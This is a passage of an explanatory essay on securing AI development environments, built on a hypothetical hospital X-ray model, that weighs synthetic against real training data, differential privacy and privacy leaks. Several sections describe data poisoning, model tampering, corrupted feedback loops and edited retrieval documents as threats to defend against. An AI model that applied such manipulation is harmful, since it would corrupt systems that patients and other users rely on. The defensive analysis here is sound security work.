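# The AI development environment as an attack surface: real data, poisoning, intellectual property and suppliers

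## How an AI development environment differs from an ordinary one

An AI development environment consists of the machines, storage, software and accounts that a team uses to collect data and then train and test a model before putting it to use. Security teams have usually spent most of their effort on production, the live system that users depend on, where customers' records are kept and a failure does immediate harm. OWASP's *Development-time threats* argues that AI changes where the effort should go, because the development environment has itself become an attack surface. It is a chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open reference on AI security from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project.

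The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the set of boundary points at which an attacker can try to enter a system or environment, affect it, or get data out of it. An office building's attack surface includes the receptionist's phone and every door, even a well-guarded one, because the term covers opportunities and not only weaknesses. The definition applies to environments as well as finished systems, so a workshop can have an attack surface separate from that of its product. Because the definition includes affecting a system or environment, an intruder who alters one file and steals nothing has still used the attack surface.

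### From the archive to the released model

A hypothetical hospital group wants a model to flag suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its image archive is a live system that radiologists use all day. The project team copies one million X-rays from the archive, along with the radiologists' written reports, into its own storage.

Preparing the data is much of the work. Engineers discard duplicates and damaged files, resize the images to the same dimensions, and use the written report for each image to label it "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Radiologists check several thousand labels by hand. The team sets aside some of the images as test data, which it does not use to train the model but later uses to measure how well the model learned.

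In training, a program feeds the remaining images to the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to shrink the error. Write xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, and f_θ(xᵢ) for the output of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for

θ* = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of images and ℓ is the rule for scoring an error. Everything on the right-hand side is a file somewhere in the development environment, and the result, θ*, becomes another one. The team then runs the candidate models on the test data, picks one, packages it and installs it in the hospitals.

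| Step | What the environment holds | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Data stores, preparation scripts, label files, logins to the source systems | One million X-rays with reports, and an account that can read the live archive |
| Training | Notebooks (documents in which data scientists write and run code), a training cluster (the linked machines that do the computing), an experiment tracker (a log of runs, settings and scores), checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) | Training code, the settings of each run, dozens of half-finished models |
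| Testing | Test data, scoring code, results | Held-back X-rays with checked labels |
| Release | A model registry (the catalogue of versions fit for use), packaged models, accounts that can install them | The approved version, and the account that delivers it to the hospitals |

The logins in that table matter as much as the data. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins of X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks for clients, describes notebooks that contain credentials for other services, and rented cloud machines whose settings contain credentials for further parts of the training infrastructure. The storage for finished runs holds the trained parameters, and the registry shows which model is best. Someone who gets into one component may therefore find credentials for the next and information about what is worth taking there.

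How finely to divide the process depends on the purpose. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) uses five phases, from data curation and labelling to operation, and states that each phase exposes an additional attack surface. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 stages for language models, starting a new one wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed, or how people reach it. Labelling is therefore separate from automated preparation, because human labellers can corrupt the labels as they make them. A radiologist's labelling account in the hospital group carries the same risk even if it cannot alter images. The 32 stages are based on a synthesis of earlier literature, not on incident data, and the paper describes its rule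 for dividing them as a heuristic.

### What ordinary practice assumes

Ordinary security rules discourage the hospital team's first act, copying live records into a development area. The best-known general rules are in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, whose text the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) reproduces unchanged. Under control 8.31, organisations should separate and secure their development, testing and production environments to protect production and its data from development and test activities. On this view, the danger comes from the developers' side, in the form of untested code, accidental changes and staff seeing business records they don't need to see. Under the same control, teams should not copy sensitive information into development and test systems unless those systems have equivalent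 controls.

Under Control 8.33, on test information, sensitive data, including anything that identifies a person, should not go into development or testing at all. The guidance also covers how to protect the copies that people make anyway. The test environment should have the same access procedures as the live one, and each act of copying needs its own authorisation and a log entry. Staff should remove the sensitive fields or mask them, which means replacing real values with harmless ones, and should delete the records as soon as the test is over. People are tempted to copy real data because, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some tests need large volumes of information that resemble the real thing as closely as possible.

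The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security requirements for organisations that handle card data, has a sharper rule. Requirement 6.5.5 of its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) bans live card numbers from pre-production environments, meaning any environment for development or testing, unless the environment lies inside the protected zone for cardholder data and meets every applicable requirement. The council observes that pre-production environments are often less secure than production because they change constantly. An earlier version of the standard banned live card numbers in testing and development without exception, according to the side-by-side listing in Cloudaware's *6.5.5 Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments*.

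Under both sets of rules, an organisation can either keep live records out of development or protect development as well as it protects the live system. For most software the first option is easy. A programmer can use an invented number in the right format to test whether a payment form rejects mistyped card numbers, and a team can test the hospital's booking screen with invented patients. A pneumonia model, however, has to learn what pneumonia looks like from images of real patients' lungs. The team can delete the names, but masking the lungs would remove what the model needs to learn. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a program produces, can replace only part of the real data. The hospital group therefore has to protect development as well as it protects the live system.

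The difficulty varies by model. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends that developers remove sensitive information and secrets from training data before use. It also suggests using payment tokens, which are stand-ins for card numbers, or shortened numbers where a system doesn't need the full one. This advice is workable for a fraud detector, which can learn from amounts, times and merchants without a usable card number. It would be much harder to follow in the hospital, where the same pixels hold both the sensitive and the useful content.

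### Seven particularities and the argument they make

OWASP lists seven "particularities" of AI development. They overlap, and they read more clearly as an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Real and sensitive data must be present. Ordinary teams typically develop with fake records, but a model has to learn from real ones.
2. Changing what is there changes the model. The data, code, settings and parameters all shape behaviour, so each is a target for manipulation.
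3. What is there is valuable to copy. Source code, settings and parameters are typically critical intellectual property.
4. Outside software and outside parties work beside it. Four of the seven particularities belong here. Developers obtain data, models, components and hosting from others. External programs run inside the environment, for instance to carry out the training. Data-processing libraries and training frameworks may run only there and never in the live system, so a check limited to what ships to users would miss them. And organisations sometimes build a model together, for example by training on separate data and combining the results.

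Protection therefore has to extend from the live system to the development environment. In the chapter itself, the word "therefore" follows only the point about real data and leads only to data protection, but the other points support more than that. If changing a file changes the model, the environment needs protection against alteration, which encrypting patient records alone would not provide. If the parameters are worth stealing, they need to be kept secret even where the training data is public. A company that trains on free satellite photographs has no confidential records to lose, but a rival could still copy its model and a saboteur could corrupt it. Each point is a separate reason to protect the development environment, even for a team to which the others don't apply.

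Outside software differs from the rest because it gives more people a way to reach the contents of the environment, not a reason to want them. A malicious library would gain its author little in a workspace of invented records and throwaway code, but it could do a great deal of damage in one that holds a million X-rays and the approved model.

The claim about change has wide support. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, argues that models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. This follows from the training formula, since changing a label yᵢ generally changes the learned parameters θ*. The formula does not settle how many labels an attacker would have to alter to achieve a useful effect, which is an empirical question.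 OWASP uses "poisoning" for every manipulation of this kind, but it helps to distinguish data poisoning, which works through the training data, from model tampering, which works through the parameters, code or settings.

Ordinary development environments also need protection. Under control 8.31, organisations should patch their development tools, control access to the environment, monitor changes to it and keep backups. OWASP accepts that an existing security management system can cover AI development once the organisation adds training data, test data, parameters and technical documentation to its list of things to protect. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project on security controls for AI, treats the security of an AI system as closely tied to that of the underlying IT infrastructure. NIST plans to adapt its existing controls instead of starting again, and its proposals include a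 set for AI developers.

The British government puts more weight on what is new. It justifies the 

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) points to "distinct differences" between AI and software, among them data poisoning and the way AI teams manage data. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, repeats this reasoning. The British code also has a direct counterpart to control 8.31. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers should create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, enforce the separation by technical means, and give each person the least access the work requires.

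### Hard cases

A data warehouse is a central store into which a company copies records from its live systems for analysis. Companies ran warehouses long before the current wave of AI, so keeping real and sensitive data outside the live system is not new. Altering rows in a warehouse also changes the reports that managers act on. But an analyst who doubts a total can trace it to its rows, correct the wrong one and run the query again. A model's output is harder to trace to its training data, because the influence of one X-ray is spread across the parameters along with that of all the others. Correcting that X-ray's label in the file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the team has to train again.

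A build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished program, partly resembles an AI development environment. It holds few sensitive records, but whoever controls it controls every copy of the product. Smith and Ingram describe faulty settings in the automated build process of TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, that would have allowed an attacker to take over build machines and publish malicious releases. Build servers also run outside software, including compilers and libraries from many suppliers, and control 8.31 covers patching these tools.

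An AI development environment is harder to review than an ordinary one. A reviewer can read a changed line of code but not a million X-rays, and would learn almost nothing from reading a model's parameters. OWASP recommends recording a checksum of the approved parameters, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does, and comparing it before release. This detects a swap made after approval, but not labels altered before training, because the checksum is computed from the parameters those labels produced.

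An AI development environment is rather like a data warehouse with a build server attached, which is an unusual combination. Warehouses suit many analysts with broad read access, while build servers suit a few people working with very little data. In the hospital project, the people who need to look at patient images work in the same environment as the files that determine the model's output to doctors, and one carelessly managed account may give access to both.

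A test system filled with live records holds the same kind of data as the hospital's training store and is just as useful to a thief. For the organisation, though, the test copy is either a breach of its own rules or an exception with an end date, since control 8.33 provides for deletion immediately after the test. A training set tends to be kept, because the team will want it for the next version of the model or to investigate why the current one missed a case. Altering the test records would also do less direct harm than altering training data, because it might let a faulty program pass but would not introduce the fault.

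The argument is weakest for a team that only writes prompts for a model on another company's servers. Such a team has no training data or parameters, but it does have a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request. OWASP counts this as an asset to protect because it determines how the model behaves. If the team also keeps real customer questions to test its prompts, the ordinary rules on test data apply, and masking is often available. The team depends almost entirely on an outside supplier. The rest of its environment resembles ordinary software development, and ordinary controls should mostly suffice.

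Some models keep learning in use. Suppose that the hospital group feeds radiologists' corrections back into training every month. A radiologist who clicks "wrong" in the live system is then in effect labelling training data. Batzolis and colleagues draw a loop from the application back to the data because hostile feedback can enter the next round of training and carry a problem from version to version. Under the NSA guidance, new data and user feedback need to meet the same security standards as the original training data. The protection of the live system still has to extend to development, but protection against poisoning also has to extend to the live system, including the button radiologists use to submit corrections.

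Documents that a model looks up at run time can change its behaviour without any training. If the hospital adds a language model that drafts reports and consults the group's treatment guidelines, anyone who can edit the guidelines can change the drafts. OWASP argues that such a document store governs the model's behaviour, as training data does, and should have the same controls. That seems right for protection against alteration, but recovery is easier because new drafts will draw on the correct guideline once the hospital restores it, with no retraining.

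These last two cases count against any definition based on a machine's location or what its owner calls it. Protection is needed wherever the data and files that shape the model are kept, and some are kept outside development. ISO/IEC 27002 makes a related allowance for ordinary software. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that organisations sometimes blur the distinction between environments deliberately, for instance by testing a product on a small group of live users.

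### "Instead of", or as well as?

The hospital has sensitive data in both its development and production environments. The team copied a million X-rays out of the live archive, but radiologists still use the originals, and the finished model receives images from new patients every day. This makes one of OWASP's claims too strong for the hospital. In its advice on dividing up data, OWASP comments that control 8.31 covers AI only partly, because the development environment typically has the sensitive data "instead of the production environment", the reverse of what is usual elsewhere.

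The remark is correct on a narrower reading. Suppose the group licenses its model to a clinic abroad. The clinic's installation contains the parameters but no training images, so the million X-rays are present in development but not in that live system. OWASP probably means this, since it says elsewhere in the chapter that training data is usually present only during development. But the live system still processes the X-rays of the clinic's own patients. OWASP also opens the chapter by saying that data protection should extend from the live system to development, which assumes that the live system has data to protect.

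Describing the images as moved rather than copied understates the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the archive has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that the development store has a 5 per cent chance because it changes more often and more people experiment in it. If the images had been moved to the development store, their exposure would be 5 per cent. Because they are in both places, the chance that they leak from at least one is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9 per cent, if the two breaches are independent. They may well not be, because the project began with an account that can read the live archive. As long as that account exists, an intruder in the development environment also has a route to the archive, which raises the 2 per cent figure.

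## Why training needs real data, and how far synthetic data can replace it

The hospital group would avoid the extra exposure if it could train its model without copying patients' X-rays. General-purpose image generators can now produce chest X-rays, and several companies sell software that generates artificial payment or patient records, so OWASP's claim that training "obviously needs to happen on real data" is less obvious than it used to be. In experiments, how well synthetic data replaces real data varies considerably from task to task.

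### Five kinds of record

| Kind | What someone has done | In the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | The X-ray with the patient's name, date of birth and report |
| Masked | Replaced chosen fields with harmless values | The name field reads "XXXX" |
| Pseudonymised | Replaced the identifying fields with a code and kept the key elsewhere | "Patient 48213", whom the archive can look up |
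| Anonymised | Removed or blurred so much that nobody can reasonably tell who it is | No name, key or exact date, and an image that nobody can match to another |
| Synthetic | Had a program produce the record | A picture of lungs that belong to no one |

Removing names is not enough to make records anonymous. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) lists three risks that must be low for data to count as anonymous under the GDPR, the European data protection regulation: that someone singles out a person, links records to that person, or infers facts about them. Chest X-rays are hard to anonymize because chests differ from person to person. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) used a network trained to judge whether two chest X-rays come from the same patient. Someone who holds one named X-ray may be able to use such a network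 to find the same patient in a collection without names.

Tables are easier to anonymise, but anonymising them removes useful information. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) reconstructs a procedure from NHS England that merges categories, coarsens times and places, deletes rows with rare values and caps high numbers at the 95th percentile. This removes the unusual patients, who are often the ones a diagnostic model most needs in its training data.

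*Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) distinguishes fully synthetic files, in which every value is artificial, from partially synthetic ones, in which only the more identifying values are. For training, the source of the link between the input and the right answer matters most. In a masked or pseudonymised X-ray, that link still comes from a patient.

### Rules that exist and rules that don't

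Invented card numbers are enough to test a payment form because the rule for a valid number is written down, so the tester knows what the form should do with each one. Invented records are often better than real ones for testing, since they can include cases the live system may never have received, such as a payment dated 31 February.

Nobody has written a rule for telling a pneumonia X-ray from a healthy one that is precise enough to program, so a model has to learn one from its training set. To invent labelled X-rays from nothing, a programmer would need to know which patterns of light and dark mean pneumonia, and anyone who knew that completely could write the program without training a model. If the team invents the training set anyway, the model learns the team's beliefs about pneumonia, including the mistaken ones.

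Much of the software around the model does follow written rules. Code that resizes images or reads labels from a file runs just as well on artificial X-rays. *Confidentiality and linked data* lists code development among the main uses of synthetic records. Researchers write and debug their programs on these records before entering the restricted facility that holds the sensitive data. The hospital's engineers could do the same, and fewer of them would then need access to the real images.

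### What the difference can cost

A generator that has learned from real records can produce better artificial ones than a programmer could invent. A simple inequality limits how much a model can lose by being trained and scored on them. Call the distribution of real cases P and that of synthetic cases Q, where a case z is an input together with its correct answer, and let ℓ be a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). Then

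E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] + TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|

E_P[ℓ] is the model's average loss on real cases and E_Q[ℓ] is its average loss on synthetic ones. TV is the total variation distance, the share of one data set that would have to change to turn it into the other. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common. The inequality holds because a case can push the real loss above the synthetic loss only if it is more common in the real data. Since the loss never exceeds 1, each such case adds at most the difference between its real and synthetic frequencies, and these differences add up to the total variation distance.

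In a hypothetical set of 10,000 card payments, 1 per cent are fraudulent, 5 per cent are foreign and 20 per cent take place at night. Exactly 100 are both foreign and at night, and 60 of those 100 are fraudulent. A crude generator learns each column separately and fills in new rows by drawing each value independently. It reproduces the overall rate in each column. It also produces the right number of foreign night-time payments, since 5 per cent of 20 per cent of 10,000 is 100. But only 1 per cent of those 100 will be fraudulent, compared with 60 per cent in the original data.

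| Kind of payment | Real | Synthetic (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, at night, fraudulent | 60 | 1 |
| Foreign, at night, honest | 40 | 99 |
| Any other, fraudulent | 40 | 99 |
| Any other, honest | 9,860 | 9,801 |

A model might learn one of two rules. The first flags every foreign night-time payment. On the real data it makes 80 mistakes (40 false alarms and 40 missed frauds), an error rate of 0.80 per cent. The second never flags anything, so it misses all 100 frauds, an error rate of 1.00 per cent. A model trained on the real data would learn the first rule and catch 60 frauds. On the synthetic data the first rule makes 198 mistakes and the second still makes 100, so a model trained on that data would learn to flag nothing.

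The total variation distance over these four kinds of payment is 118 in 10,000, or 1.18 per cent. The inequality therefore limits the real error of the rule that flags nothing to 2.18 per cent. This bound is correct but does not help the bank, because the rule catches no fraud. A small distance is weak reassurance when the cases that matter are rare. A generator that left out fraud entirely would be even closer to the real data, at a distance of 1 per cent.

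A large distance does not necessarily make synthetic data useless either. If a generator stamps a watermark on every X-ray and no real X-ray has one, the distance is 1 and the inequality gives no guarantee, but the images may still show lungs realistically.

*Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) reports measurements that parallel the payments example. A classifier trained on real records had an accuracy of 0.931 and an F1 score of 0.644 (F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of alarms that were correct). When the classifier was trained on synthetic data from a generator labelled "Independent", accuracy was still 0.883, but F1 fell to zero. With data from a generator labelled "RandomForest", F1 was 0.612, so changing the generator avoided most of the loss.

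### Train on synthetic, test on real

The usual experiment is called "train on synthetic, test on real". Researchers set aside some real records for testing and fit a generator to the rest. They train one model on the real training records and another on the generator's output, then test both on the records they set aside. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) calls the absolute difference between the two scores the utility gap. Most of the scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

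For fraud detection, the gap between training on real and synthetic data is large. In *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, Sajja (2026) used a public set of 590,540 online card payments, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent, with the earliest 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing. Training on the real payments gave an AUROC of 0.903, while training on the output of four generators gave 0.806, 0.798, 0.681 and 0.523. The generator whose columns looked most like the real ones came third. Another, at its default settings, cut the share of fraud from 3.5 to about 0.03 per cent, and Sajja had to set it to produce the right number of frauds. As in the invented example, anyone comparing the two data sets as a whole could have missed this drop, because it is a distance of only about 0.035 on the fraud column.

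Sajja's explanation is that these generators write one row at a time, while fraud often shows in the relation between rows. For example, a thief may test a stolen card with several payments within minutes, or a ring of accounts may share one device. On measures of timing and bursts, the synthetic data was 24 to 39 times as far from the real data as two random halves of the real data were from each other. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the generators produced no card identities and Sajja assigned the rows to cards at random, which could hardly have preserved any bursts. The AUROC figures don't depend on this step.

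Synthetic data has worked better for chest X-rays. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, asked Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, for 300 X-rays, half with pneumonia and half healthy. They trained one classifier on 220 of these and another on 220 real X-rays. On a set of 5,856 real images, the classifier trained on synthetic data scored 0.792 and the one trained on real data scored 0.845. On another set of 14,863 real images, the scores were 0.877 and 0.908. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leaving watermarks and badly framed edges in the synthetic images lowered the 0.792 score to 0.643.

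This is a remarkable result for a generator that nobody had fitted to hospital records for the purpose, but 220 images is a weak baseline. Peng and colleagues say they did not design the study to show that synthetic images are as good as real ones. For a separate test, they adapted an existing X-ray model with 2,000 real images, and it scored 0.965 on 200 images from the larger test set. The model and the test images differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a hospital with a million X-rays would get a considerably worse model by training on a few hundred artificial ones instead.

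More synthetic images help. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), a model trained on 565,000 synthetic X-rays did marginally worse than one trained on 66,000 real ones when tested on images from the same source as the real training data. On three outside collections, it scored higher on two (0.715 against 0.661 and 0.753 against 0.721) and about the same on the third (0.635 against 0.641). This is the best evidence against OWASP's "obviously". For chest CT scans, *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) reports a small drop in performance on one data set and a clearer drop on another, both statistically significant.

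Dutt and colleagues compared 11 X-ray generators, most of which they first trained on 237,388 real images. Classifiers trained only on the generators' output were usually worse than the one trained on real images, though the best generator's images worked as well as real ones for most findings. The more common a finding was, the better the generated images of it tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.947 across 14 findings. The generators did well with healthy chests, which had 78,939 training images, and worst with a rare group of problems in the lining of the lungs, which had 2,024. A hospital that has few real images of a rare disease therefore also has few with which to train a generator to produce more.

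Synthetic data works better as a supplement to real data than as a replacement. When Dutt and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic images to 20,000 real ones, the average score rose from 0.73 to 0.76 with the better generators. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues added synthetic ultrasound images of neck arteries for an under-represented age group, the score for age prediction rose from 0.719 to 0.747. This is useful to the hospital group, but the real images remain in the development environment.

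### Why the test data must be real too

Peng's team first tested its pneumonia classifier on 50 synthetic X-rays held out from training, where it scored 0.994. The same approach scored 0.792 and 0.877 on the two collections of real X-rays. A synthetic test measures how well the model has learned the generator's version of pneumonia, so it can miss errors that the two share. In the payment example, the worse rule would even score higher on a synthetic test.

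The inequality also implies that even a team that trains only on synthetic data needs real records to find out whether the training worked. A synthetic test estimates E_Q[ℓ], the loss on synthetic cases. To infer the loss on real cases from this estimate, the team needs the distance between P and Q, which it cannot measure without a sample from P.

A model's test score can depend heavily on whose real records are used. Peng and colleagues also trained a model on synthetic photographs of the eye to recognise a detached retina. It scored 0.963 on a public collection and 0.663 on a private one. An established eye model fell by about as much, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the synthetic training probably did not cause the drop. A hospital that relied on the public collection would have greatly overestimated how well either model performs on its own patients.

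A test set can be much smaller than a training set. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, 5,000 test images are enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Rare diseases need more images, because each disease has to appear often enough to measure the model's accuracy on it. If the hospital replaced all its training images with synthetic ones but kept its real test images, its store of real X-rays would fall from a million to some thousands, which would be a significant gain in security. The remaining images would have the most carefully checked labels.

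### Text, games and simulations

Some models learn a great deal from artificial data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, without using human games. This was possible because the rules of each game completely define the environment in which the program has to perform. A simulated game is a real game, so P and Q are the same distribution, whereas nobody has an equally complete simulator for pneumonia.

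Finance lies somewhere in between. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) argues for simulated transactions because researchers control the fraud scenarios completely and can insert schemes not yet found in any archive. To build *PersonaLedger*, Bruss and Huang (2026) had a language model play invented customers while a separate program enforced accounting rules. This produced 30 million transactions from 23,000 users. Such data is good for comparing detectors and rehearsing known types of fraud. A detector trained on it can find the kinds of fraud the data's makers thought of. Sajja observes that the hand-written rules in an earlier simulator can preserve the timing of fraud but don't extend to new patterns.

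Developers of language models also train on text that other models have written. This works best where something outside the generator can check the result. If a model writes 50 solutions to a programming exercise and the developer keeps the three that pass the tests, the tests add information that the generator didn't reliably have. X-rays have no equivalent test, so the developer has to ask a radiologist or wait to see what happens to the patient. The model that writes the text also learned from human writing, so training on its output still depends indirectly on real data.

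Repeating the step can do damage. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model output makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, an effect known as model collapse (summarised in *Technohybridism*, 2026). For example, suppose that 2 in 1,000 X-rays show a rare disease, and a generator reproduces that frequency perfectly. The probability that a set of 1,000 synthetic images contains no example of the disease is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14 per cent. If the next generator learns from such a set alone, the disease is permanently lost from the synthetic data.

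That result assumed a careless developer. *Technohybridism* also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reported in the same year that collapse can be avoided if synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it. In the small case, this means the two original X-rays stay in the training set. Researchers have since disagreed about how far this finding holds. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), one group holds that accumulation only delays the collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough share of real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion under which the real share can shrink towards zero without collapse, but its setting is the repeated estimation of the mean and spread of a bell curve, which is far simpler than modelling lung X-rays or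 language. The collapse reported in 2024 no longer looks inevitable, but the proposed remedies mostly involve keeping the real data, which would not suit a hospital that hopes to delete its copy.

### Differential privacy

A different approach is to train on real data and limit what the result can reveal. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

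Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains a patient's X-ray and D′ does not. Then no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with the X-ray as without it, apart from a tiny allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so someone studying the finished model learns almost nothing about whether the patient was in the data. At ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 9 it is about 8,100, a much weaker guarantee. In practice, the training program limits how far each image can move the parameters at each step and then adds random noise.

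The noise reduces accuracy. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. The loss depended heavily on the model's earlier training. With ε at most 1, a model first trained on other chest X-rays lost 5.1 points of AUROC on a scale of 100, falling from an average of about 87 to 82. One first trained on labelled everyday photographs lost 17.8 points. Models with no earlier training scored between 50 and 57 at every privacy setting, hardly better than guessing. Losses were largest on small collections. With 12,000 training images, the model first trained on photographs dropped from 88.5 to 59.4.

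A loss of five points could be acceptable to a hospital that wants to publish its model. But the model with that small loss had already learned from 153,255 real X-rays without any privacy protection. When the researchers made that first stage private as well, the final model still needed real patient data and averaged 77 at the strictest setting.

Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from the finished model, including any training examples the model would otherwise have memorised, but it does not protect the hospital's stored images. The training program still has to read the original images at every step, so they have to be in the development environment. An intruder who copies the image store gets all of them, whatever the value of ε.

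### The sensitive store moves upstream

Most of the better synthetic data has the same limitation, because its generators have to learn from real data. Bruss and Huang point out that learned generators of financial records still need private data for their own training. Ganev and De Cristofaro add that even a large general model often needs further training on the sensitive records before its output is good enough, because public data may not resemble those records. If the hospital group fits a generator to its archive, the million X-rays go to the machine that trains the generator instead of the one that trains the classifier, and both machines are in the development environment.

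Using synthetic data may still be worthwhile because it can reduce the exposure of real data. Suppose four people build the generator and 40 work on the classifier. If those 40 can manage with synthetic images, the number of accounts that can open a real X-ray drops from 44 to four, and the team can delete its copy of the real X-rays once the generator is finished. OWASP recommends restricting access within the development environment for the same reason, and synthetic data is one way to let people without access keep working.

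Peng's experiment is a partial exception, since the hospital would not have to supply any training images to a general-purpose generator. The real data would instead come from whatever images the generator's developer collected. Peng and colleagues warn that these may have included the public X-ray collections that researchers use for testing, which would inflate the results. The hospital would also depend on an outside supplier for information about how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

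### What synthetic records give away

The plan for the 40 engineers works only if synthetic records are safe to share. These records can expose people in the real data, although many assume they can't because they describe nobody. In a 2022 USENIX Security study, Stadler and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a synthetic data set could tell if a particular person was among the real records behind it. In a data set of cancer patients, that alone reveals a diagnosis. Randomly chosen people were nearly always safe, but people with unusual records often were not. For one patient with an unusual hospital record, one generator gave practically no more protection than publishing the original data.

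Two generators with differential privacy also failed to protect privacy at first. Their guarantee was sound in theory, but the software took the range of values from the real data before applying the protection, so one extreme value could expose a person. After Stadler and colleagues fixed this, the protection mostly worked, but it made the synthetic data considerably less useful.

Later work found more privacy problems with ordinary generators. Vendors commonly check that synthetic records are no closer to the training records than other real records are. For *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic data sets, most of which passed such checks. Attacks worked just as well on the data sets that passed as on those that failed. People with unusual records were not the only ones at risk. When the team tested every record in one census data set,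 the attack did clearly better than guessing for 20 per cent of them. The attack took considerable resources, requiring similar data from elsewhere and 1,000 imitation generators for each target. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors still rely on similarity checks alone.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that gives an idea of what a skilled attacker can do. Teams tried to identify which transactions from a Czech bank had been used to train several generators. They were allowed to wrongly flag 10 per cent of the records that had not been used, so guessing would have found 10 per cent of those that had. The winners found 25 per cent using only the synthetic data, and 46 per cent with access to the generator itself.

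Dutt and colleagues tested X-ray generators by giving each one 2,000 descriptions from its training data and producing ten images per description. For 10 to 25 per cent of the descriptions, at least one image resembled the original patient closely enough to count as a high risk. The test is severe because an outsider would rarely know the exact descriptions. The network used to measure resemblance is also far from perfect, as real pairs of X-rays from the same patient scored an average of only 0.59 out of 1. Images of diseased lungs carried more risk than images of healthy ones.

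Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that generating synthetic data does not on its own amount to anonymisation, but that differential privacy can in the right circumstances. A generator trained with differential privacy can produce any number of records without weakening the privacy guarantee. The hospital would have to accept the loss of accuracy, which is likely to be greatest for rare diseases, because hiding the influence of any one patient leaves little to learn from when only a few patients have the disease.

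The generator needs protection as well. Until about 2022, vendors typically discarded it after making one data set, but newer products keep it available so that customers can order more records. The gap between 25 and 46 per cent in the contest shows how much access to the generator can help an attacker. If the hospital group keeps its X-ray generator, the file belongs in the same restricted area as the X-rays.

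## How training and test data leak

A development-time data leak occurs when someone gains unauthorized access to training or test data through the development environment. OWASP counts both accidents and attacks as leaks, and treats suppliers' systems as part of the environment. An intruder who copies the hospital group's X-rays from the project's storage causes such a leak, and so does an engineer who accidentally puts a folder of them on a public website.

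Data can also leak through use, when an outsider sends inputs to the released model and works out something about the training data from its outputs. The hospital can make this harder by limiting the number of queries, logging them and filtering the answers. A stolen checkpoint combines the two kinds of leak, because the thief takes it from the development environment and then extracts data from it as an outsider would, but without query limits or logs.

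### Copies, links and borrowed accounts

The hospital's million X-rays soon exist in several versions: the originals, the resized images, a sample on someone's laptop, a backup, and a batch at a labelling firm. Each has its own list of people who can open it, and deleting one leaves the others in place.

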